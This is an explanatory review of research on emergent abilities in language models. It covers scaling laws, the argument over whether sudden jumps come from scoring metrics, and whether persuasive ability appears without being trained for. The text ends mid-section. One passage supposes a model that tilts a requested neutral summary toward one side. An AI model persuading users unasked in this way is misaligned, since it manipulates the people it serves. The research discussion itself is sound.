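# Emergent capabilities in large language models, and whether persuasive ability appears without being trained for

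## What "emergent" means and how persuasion is measured

An emergent ability is one that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced this definition in a 2022 paper that collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large models did much better. Researchers have since disagreed about whether models gain abilities suddenly and unpredictably as they get larger, or whether the suddenness comes mostly from how researchers score the tests.

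Persuasion is the ability to change what a person thinks. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who ranked large-scale manipulation of public opinion among the most worrying and plausible risks of future models. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments, calls persuasion an emergent capability but does not specify in which sense. The sense matters because developers would need to test every new model for persuasive ability if it could appear suddenly without anyone aiming for it. If it comes mainly from deliberate training, monitoring should focus on who does that training.

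### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, which are words or parts of words. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "seven" a very low one. The program is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

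In the first stage, pre-training, developers start with random weights and run the network over an enormous body of text. At each token, the training procedure compares the network's prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of that token. The average error over all these predictions is the pre-training loss. For a single token, the usual formula is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss falls as that probability rises, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

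Post-training is all training after pre-training. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and usually also on people's judgements of its replies. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) traces the practice of pre-training on a large corpus and then fine-tuning on labelled examples to GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series.

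Scale means the size of a model or of its training. Researchers measure it in parameters, tokens of training text, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested models across a wide range of scale. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which by this rule took 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Llama3-405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly five thousand times as much.

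Pre-training loss falls with scale in a regular way. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that a simple formula, a scaling law, fits the relation well:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. If b = 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

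The score on a single task need not follow any such curve, partly because the loss averages over every kind of text. If one token in a hundred thousand came from a chess transcript, a model could go from hopeless to competent at chess and the average would hardly move. Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn separate skills abruptly, at different times, and that thousands of these small steps add up to a smooth curve. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this view with evidence that the steps coincide with the learning of particular attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens the network uses to predict the next one.

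Scoring also matters. Exact match gives 1 for a completely right answer and 0 for anything else, so it does not register partial progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such a score can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Performance also does not always improve with scale. Hackenburg and colleagues (2024) point to tasks on which it falls as models grow, or falls and then recovers.

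### Four claims in one word

The idea of emergence owes much to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that the laws governing particles do not let anyone work out how large collections of particles will behave, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". His best example was superconductivity, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had every fundamental law they needed.

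Wei and colleagues cited Anderson when they applied the word to language models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) write in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the language-model literature has since conflated several meanings. Some writers use "emergence" for surprising or sudden jumps in accuracy, and others for capacities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Neither use has much to do with the technical one. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) had already counted at least four uses. One covers anything a model picks up from its pre-training data, and they suggest "learned" would be enough for that.

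It helps to separate four claims:

- The ability appears sharply, going from absent to present over a small increase in scale.
- Nobody could have forecast, from smaller models, the scale at which it would appear.
- Nobody trained the model for it.
- Something inside the network reorganised when the ability appeared.

Writers often make two or more of these claims together. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues described GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". But one claim can be true when another is false. Suppose a company trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and tests whether they can convert dates to the Hebrew calendar. The first four get 1%, 2%, 1% and 3% of the dates right, and the fifth gets 84%. The jump is sharp, but the company had put 200,000 worked conversions into the training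 text of all five models, so it had trained for the ability. If the scores had instead been 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70%, with no worked conversions in the text, the ability would have been untrained but also gradual and easy to forecast.

The claim about training is the hardest to pin down. Rogers and Luccioni say it can mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability, or only that the developers did not know the data contained such material. They argue that nobody has shown a case of the stronger kind. Companies do not disclose the training data for their commercial models, and even for open models researchers lack a method for tracing an output to the training text that produced it. The weaker kind is common but, in their view, not very interesting. On this reading, training a model becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists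 on the Web". For example, a chatbot can produce plausible chess moves because the web is full of chess transcripts.

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve "emergent" for a reorganisation within a system. In physics, a property is emergent when a shorter description of the system becomes possible and still predicts what the system does. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass and ignore the position of each molecule. The change need not be sudden. In a language model, the equivalent would be a compact internal structure that explains the model's performance without reference to individual weights. Their candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello that formed an internal representation of the board. Scale played no part in that experiment. They are cautious about this example because the evidence that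 the network uses the representation to choose its moves is weak, and another study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

They also argue that a sudden jump in performance is, by itself, weak evidence of emergence. A computer program missing its last line does nothing, but works once that line is added. Similarly, a network could learn the parts of a skill one by one and improve suddenly when it learns the last part, without the kind of reorganisation they have in mind.

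Some researchers reject so strict a test. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that language models are complex nonlinear systems whose behaviour nobody can derive from the workings of single artificial neurons, and that this is enough to make their abilities emergent in the same sense as many phenomena in physics and biology. He thinks the quarrel over metrics misses the point. Rogers and Luccioni would accept something like this, but they note that it is equally true of a simple network that sorts film reviews into good and bad, so it does not distinguish large language models. The disagreement is partly about words. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary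 or sufficient for it. Evidence about sharpness therefore cannot settle whether a network reorganised, and neither sharpness nor reorganisation shows what the developers trained the network to do.

### What "trained for persuasion" can mean

Whether a model was trained to persuade depends on what counts as such training. Kinds of training can be ranked by how directly they reward persuasion.

1. Text prediction only. Developers pre-train the model and stop there. Nobody has aimed at persuasion, although the training text will include a good deal of it, such as newspaper columns, advertisements and sermons.
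2. General instruction tuning. Developers train the model on instructions of all kinds with good responses to them. For their 2025 study Hackenburg and colleagues tuned a set of open models on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary dialogue, so that they could compare models of different sizes without differences in tuning getting in the way.
3. Training on human approval. People judge which of several replies they prefer, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
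4. Training or selection on measured belief change. Here the signal is how far people actually changed their minds.

The 2025 study also includes two methods that count as training for persuasion. In the first, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations drawn from the 9,000 most persuasive in an earlier experiment. In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a person's belief would shift. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This selection doesn't change the persuading model's weights, but it counts as training for persuasion because it optimises the replies to change minds.

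Training on human approval is difficult to classify. A person can like a reply without being persuaded by it, so approval and persuasion are different targets. But people may well prefer replies that sound confident and well argued, in which case training on approval could make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. Outsiders also can't easily tell what went into a commercial model, because the large companies keep most of their post-training methods private. On the stricter of Rogers and Luccioni's two readings, even text prediction counts as exposure to persuasion, because the data included sermons and advertisements.

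Prompting a model to be persuasive does not train it. The basic prompt in the 2025 study gave the model only one instruction about method, "Be as persuasive as you can". Such an instruction can change how the model argues during that conversation, but it does not change the model's weights. A persuasive reply therefore draws on whatever ability earlier training had already produced.

### How a persuasion experiment works

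Researchers can mark a model's mathematics test automatically, but persuasion has no set of correct answers to mark against. Hackenburg and colleagues stress in their 2024 study that the only reliable way to measure persuasiveness is to observe changes in real people's attitudes.

The standard design is a randomised experiment. Researchers recruit participants, usually online, and a computer randomly assigns each one to a treatment or control group. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks with an AI system, and the control group does neither. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's mean rating minus the control group's, in percentage points. Because assignment is random, any difference beyond chance variation comes from the message or conversation.

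Suppose that 600 people, split evenly into a treatment group and a control group, rate the statement "Public transport should be free", and that both groups average 48 at the start. The treatment group then spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for free transport. Afterwards the treatment group averages 59 and the control group 50, so the persuasive effect is 59 − 50 = 9 percentage points. Comparing the treatment group with its own starting point would have given 11, but the control group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because seeing the statement a second time made people reconsider. The same 9-point average effect could mean that everyone shifted by 9 points, or that a quarter of the group shifted by 36 and the rest stayed where they were.

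These averages are noisy because people start from very different opinions. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval around the effect in this example runs from about 4 to 14. That interval is narrow enough to show that the chatbot persuades people, but far too wide to show that it beats a rival by one point. Comparisons between models need much larger samples, which is why the 2024 study recruited 25,982 people and the 2025 study 76,977. The 2025 study also asked for a rating beforehand, which reduces the noise by letting researchers adjust for each person's starting opinion.

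Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. If one model has an effect of 6 percentage points and another has an effect of 9, the second is more persuasive by 3 percentage points, or by 50%, and headlines tend to use the larger number.

Some studies add a group that reads or hears arguments from humans, to test whether an AI system persuades as well as a person. The control group shows whether either has any effect. Other studies only ask people how persuasive a message seems to them. Noels and colleagues class this as indirect evidence, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion. They also note that most experiments measure opinions immediately after exposure and that follow-ups weeks later are rare. A 9-point shift in a survey does not establish that people would vote differently.

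### Persuading when asked and persuading unasked

In both Hackenburg studies, the researchers told the model which position to argue for, so the experiments measured its ability to persuade on request. This is typical of the field. The survey by Noels and colleagues defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction, and it includes only studies in which someone used a language model to generate text for that purpose.

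A model's tendency to persuade people without being asked is different from its ability to persuade on request. A user might ask for a neutral summary of the arguments about nuclear power and receive one that favours one side. A model could have either property without the other. For example, a highly persuasive model might give balanced answers until someone asks it to argue. To measure the tendency, researchers would have to choose an ordinary task with no persuasive goal, randomly assign people to do it with the model, and check whether their opinions shifted in a consistent direction. Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities in terms of tasks that a prompt sets, so their definition applies to persuasion on request, not to this tendency.

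## Arithmetic in GPT-3: the claim of a sudden jump and its re-scoring

The dispute over sudden abilities began with arithmetic. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained eight models of different sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and tested each on arithmetic problems such as "What is 556 plus 497?" They used 2,000 random problems of each kind and scored the answers by exact match. In the main version of the test, the prompt began with 50 solved examples.

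*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) later listed each model's training compute, which the table shows beside the model's accuracy.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 0.30% |
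| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | 80.4% |

The smallest GPT-3 model got 3 of the 2,000 three-digit sums right. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18, although its training took about fifty times as much compute. The next model, with 13 billion parameters, took less than twice that compute and got 168, and the largest, with 175 billion, got about 1,600. Most of the rise happened between the last two models. OpenAI had trained no models between those sizes, so the scores can't show whether accuracy jumped at some point or climbed steadily.

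GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it may have memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than in recall. The search makes it very unlikely that GPT-3 copied most of its answers, but the training text could still have contained a great many other sums. On Rogers and Luccioni's distinction, this is the weaker kind of untrained ability, which the developers did not aim for but the model may well have learned from its data.

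### From one graph to a catalogue

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic highlighted the three-digit scores. They described the graph as a "hockey stick", with arithmetic absent across several orders of magnitude of model size and then appearing suddenly. They saw no conflict with the smooth scaling laws for loss, and compared the problem to forecasting the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a particular day. They were concerned about safety, because a developer who can forecast a model's average performance may still be surprised by a specific ability.

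Wei and colleagues generalized this observation by defining an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The definition sets no limit on the range of scale the rise may cover, and model families often come in widely spaced sizes. Google's PaLM, for example, came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so any rise in its performance had to appear as a step between models that differed roughly eightfold in size.

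Wei and colleagues' leading example was a benchmark that combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model built for dialogue, needed about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters to improve. They did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. On 14 tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. They suggested that the reasons might include better training data and design changes, such as splitting numbers into separate digits.

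The Word in Context test shows why some researchers found these jumps striking. The model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" in a sentence about a river and "bank" in a sentence about a loan would be a mismatch. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Brown and colleagues thought the design might be at fault, because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and they proposed training a model of similar size that processes it in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design, but its performance jumped above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which was eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3 model. GPT-3's failure therefore did not prove that left-to-right models could not do the task.

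Most of the other examples came from BIG-Bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. The tasks include unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, spotting irony and finding a checkmate in one move. To find out which kinds of task produced jumps, two of the co-authors on the 2022 paper went through 210 of them and sorted the performance curves by hand. They had no numerical cut-off for "near-random" and acknowledged that the label was partly subjective, but they agreed on every task they marked as emergent. Their lists contain:

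- 67 tasks on which performance stayed near random and then rose well above it,
- 58 on which it improved smoothly,
- 45 on which no model beat guessing,
- 40 that fitted none of these groups, for example because the task had too few test items or the models got worse as they grew.

Arithmetic tasks fell into all four groups. Performance improved smoothly on several versions of a simple arithmetic task and jumped on the benchmark behind the leading example. No model could do multistep arithmetic. A task called simply "arithmetic" went into the last group because performance took off at about a billion parameters, earlier than the categories allowed for. Wei and colleagues had expected mathematics to supply more of the jumps than it did, and they found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were most likely to jump. It is hard to say, then, that arithmetic as such appears at a particular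 size, because the results vary with the sums and with how the test presents them.

Wei then compiled a longer catalogue, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. He added 51 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice examination covering fields such as law and astronomy, along with seven abilities from individual papers and 12 prompting or training techniques that help only large models. For 44 of the 51 subjects, the ability appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and the next smaller version had 7 billion. Like the jump in GPT-3's addition, these jumps fall in a roughly tenfold gap in size where nobody had trained a model.

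By spring 2023, many researchers treated the unpredictability of new skills in language models as an established fact. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey for non-specialists, states that it was largely impossible to predict when models would start to show specific skills.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

The main objection came from Stanford in the same month. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities may seem sharp and unpredictable because of how researchers score the answers, even if the model improves smoothly.

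Their argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The argument needs only a smooth fall, and the power law serves as a convenient example. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, that probability is:

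p = exp(−loss)

Now suppose the right answer is L tokens long and the researcher uses exact match. The model scores only if it gets every token right. If the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, the chance of getting all of them right is:

exact match ≈ p^L

A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens. The expected number is roughly L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. Exact-match accuracy is roughly p^L, so it stays close to zero until p is fairly high.

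In a hypothetical example, five models, each ten times larger than the last, give five-token answers. The loss halves with each increase in size, without any sudden change.

| Relative scale | Loss per token | Chance of one right token | Exact match on five tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20.2% | 0.03% | 3.99 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 44.9% | 1.8% | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67.0% | 13.5% | 1.65 |
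| 1,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 36.8% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 60.7% | 0.48 |

The second model already gets more than two tokens right on average, against one for the first. But on a graph from 0 to 100%, both models' exact-match scores would look like zero, and the ability would seem to start with the third. It would seem to start even later if the answers were longer. With ten-token answers, each exact-match figure in the table would move down one row, and a model would have to be ten times larger to get the same score. This fits GPT-3's results, in which the largest model got about 80% of three-digit additions right but only about 25% of four-digit ones and 10% of five-digit ones.

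A small test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. The smallest model in the table gets about one answer in 3,000 exactly right. It would have a 97% chance of getting none right on a 100-item test, and about a 50% chance on a test of 2,000 items, the number OpenAI used. The chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000335)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 8,900 items. A researcher with a smaller test could easily record a zero and conclude that the model lacked the ability. A test with n items can't measure an accuracy much below 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a problem of resolution.

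Multiple-choice questions usually don't require the model to produce a string of tokens, but their scoring also has a threshold. The usual rule gives 1 if the model assigns more probability to the right option than to any other, and 0 otherwise. If four models of increasing size give the right answer to a two-option question probabilities of 30%, 40%, 48% and 55%, they score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.20. In Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, Schaeffer compares this kind of scoring to judging basketball players only by whether they make 90% of their shots. If a few players just below that line each make one more shot, the number of players who pass can multiply while the average barely changes.

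### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 models. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer), performance improved smoothly. After adding more test items, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Exact match fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional token in the answer, as the formula implies.

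These results show that much of the flat part of the curve came from the scoring, but they are weaker evidence about the jump itself. OpenAI offered outside researchers only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues had located the jump, was not among them. The two largest models differ 26-fold in size, so performance could have risen quite abruptly between them even though a smooth line fits all four points.

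OpenAI's original scores allow a rough check on the formula. If exact match equals p^L, its negative logarithm is L times the loss, so that logarithm should follow the same power law as the loss for answers of any length. For three-digit addition, it falls by 28% between the smallest model and the one with 6.7 billion parameters, over a fiftyfold increase in compute. It then falls by 47% between that model and the next, which has 13 billion parameters and used less than twice the compute. No single power law gives both figures. Part of the mismatch could be due to chance, since the smallest model got only three answers right. Part could come from how tokens are chosen. The formula assumes that a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but researchers often make a model give its most probable token every time. The right token is then chosen as soon as it becomes the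 most probable, which adds another threshold. A real change in how the models add, between those two sizes, would also fit the scores.

The second test covered BIG-Bench as a whole. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under every reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under a few. To detect jumps automatically, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench project that divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. Scores of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 84% would get about 52 on this measure, while 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70% would get 4. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 metrics showed possible jumps. Of the cases Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% fell under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice rule.

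That figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics, because most jumps would then fall under them whatever the cause. For stronger evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped and re-scored its public outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. The tasks, models and outputs were the same, so only the metric could explain the difference.

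For the third test they tried to create jumps on purpose in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a metric that counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off. For some cut-offs, this ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. The experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

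Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the possibility that some apparent jumps are due to chance. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, BIG-Bench has about 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear. Even if every model improved smoothly, noise would probably make a few of the performance curves look abrupt, and a list of only the abrupt ones would include them.

### The replies

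The idea that loss can improve smoothly while success appears suddenly goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). In that paper, Tom Henighan and colleagues reported that the loss on the right answers to arithmetic problems improved smoothly across the GPT-3 models, but they also saw stages in the models' behaviour. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave little probability to either correct name. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

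Wei and colleagues had themselves considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where its accuracy had jumped. On all six, loss improved with scale even among the small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. They agreed that these models had been improving in a way accuracy did not measure, but said this neither explained why accuracy began to rise at a particular scale nor made that scale predictable. On three of the tasks, including the arithmetic one, loss also began to fall faster at the same scale as the jump in accuracy, a bend in the curve they called an "elbow".

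Another result from Wei and colleagues raises a doubt about what a smooth loss curve measures. On the three multiple-choice tasks, they tracked the probabilities of both right and wrong answers. As the models grew, the average log-probabilities of the two at first moved together, and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give less extreme probabilities, which improves the loss without helping the model tell right from wrong. For example, two models might both guess on questions with two options. The first always puts 99% on one option and is right half the time, so its average loss is about 2.3. The second puts 50% on each option, so its loss is about 0.7. The second model has a much better loss and a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.49), but it is no better at picking the right answer. Smooth improvement in the Brier score could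 therefore partly reflect models becoming less overconfident before they get better at choosing the right answer.

The two sides also disagreed about partial credit. Wei and colleagues had re-scored three tasks that ask for written answers with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which reward an answer for sharing words or phrases with the correct one. The jumps remained, so they concluded that exact match was at best part of the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU and ROUGE also change sharply. BLEU multiplies together scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence gets zero even if most of its words are right. In their simulations, a small change in the error per token produced a large change in both metrics. This is a fair answer for BLEU and ROUGE, but it also means that a partial-credit metric can't be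 assumed to rule out an artificial jump until someone checks how it responds to small improvements.

Wei and colleagues also pointed out that many jumps occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and can't be partly right. The formula p^L can't explain these jumps, because L is effectively one. Schaeffer and colleagues explain them by the threshold in the multiple-choice rule, and point to the LaMDA result under the Brier score. That reply works for the tasks they re-scored. It doesn't cover PaLM, Chinchilla or Gopher, another DeepMind model, because outsiders couldn't obtain those models' outputs. These families account for many of the entries in the catalogue, including Word in Context.

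Wei gave a different kind of reply in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, an essay he wrote after the release of GPT-4. He argued that people often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. If a model goes from useless to reliable over a tenfold increase in scale, users experience a jump regardless of how the loss changed. This is a good point about what matters, but in making it Wei concedes most of what Schaeffer and colleagues said about the cause.

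Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He also noted that on one of the six LaMDA tasks, converting phonetic symbols, the loss itself had a large kink that would be hard to foresee.

Other critics suggested that the jump would disappear on an ordinary axis. Researchers usually plot scale on a logarithmic one, which gives each tenfold increase the same width. Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic results on an ordinary axis and found that the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. Critics also argued that a finer series of models would show a continuous climb, since adding one parameter to a million could hardly turn guessing into reliable answers. Wei agreed in principle, but he was interested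 in how performance stays flat below some size and rises above it, so that someone who has only the flat points can't predict the rise. The worked example above supports him if that person measures only exact match, but not if they also measure the loss, which fell steadily from the start.

His last examples included tasks on which performance declines across several model sizes and then climbs steeply. He doubted that any change of metric would make such a curve look smooth. Similarly, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) lowers the scores of small models, which tend to make mistakes in their reasoning, and raises those of large ones.

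### How far the objection reaches

The public version of the objection was stronger than the paper. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said of human-level general AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper states that large language models may well display emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Its experiments support this more modest position by showing that a jump under exact match or multiple-choice scoring is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model. Showing such a change requires a jump under a metric that would register gradual progress, with enough test items to measure low scores. Later experiments reported jumps that meet these requirements.

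Predicting an ability also takes more than a smooth curve. A developer would have to extrapolate the loss on the task and then convert it into the score that matters, and the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose the developer in the worked example forecasts a loss of 0.10 for the largest model and the true figure is 0.15. The expected number of wrong tokens rises only from 0.48 to 0.70, but exact match drops from 61% to 47%. If the answers were 20 tokens long, exact match would drop from 13.5% to 5%. Smoothness makes a forecast possible in principle, and several groups have since tried to make one. The developer also has to know which task to measure, and Brown and colleagues could plot GPT-3's arithmetic only because they had thought to test it.

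Deliberate training can greatly reduce the size at which a model begins to do arithmetic, though none of the above bears on whether anyone trained GPT-3 for it. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum. The method began to help with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters, less than a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, which could hardly add two-digit numbers.

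Working through the steps before answering can also change a model's score without any change in scale. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports exact-match results for several commercial and open models on calculations that had to be right to 15 significant digits. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 14.2% of the multiplications right at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its highest. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models on three-digit addition.

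Schaeffer and colleagues end their list of limitations with human judgement, which may have thresholds of its own. Persuasion is one example. Its usual measure, mean agreement, records small changes, so all-or-nothing scoring could not cause a sudden rise in it. But if many people are close to changing sides in a vote, a slightly more persuasive model could change many votes while mean agreement shifts by only a point or two.

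## Jumps that remain under smooth metrics: loss thresholds and repeated training runs

On some tasks, jumps remain even when researchers use a metric that registers partial progress, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause of every jump. The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested these checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. All the models had the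 same basic design and the same mixture of training text.

### Ability plotted against loss

Du and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss because size and compute are poor guides to how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less training compute, because it was trained on more text with better filtering. When the researchers plotted scores against compute, their own three models followed different curves on most tasks, but the curves coincided when they plotted scores against loss. A small model after long training scored about the same as a large one after short training if their losses were equal.

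On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. At a loss of 2.2, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the right token is about 11%. The 28 smaller models stayed close to guessing on these four benchmarks, so the evidence for the threshold comes from the three main models.

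The researchers then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Performance rose above guessing at the same loss on both metrics as it did on ordinary accuracy. Having too few test questions can't explain the flat part either. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a model that guesses will rarely score more than 0.7 percentage points above or below 25%.

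The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but a model can improve it just by becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues therefore use 0.75 as the baseline for guessing, the score a model gets on their version of the metric by always assigning 25% to each of the four options. Their models beat that baseline only after the loss fell below 2.2.

They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps disappear by using the Brier score. They read the published graph as showing that only the largest LaMDA model did better than a model that gives every option the same probability. If so, the smaller models could have improved smoothly just by becoming less overconfident. This reading depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the score by the number of options. If the guess is right, the Brier score results are much weaker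 evidence that the ability grew gradually.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition on this basis: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write performance above guessing as a function of the loss L:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

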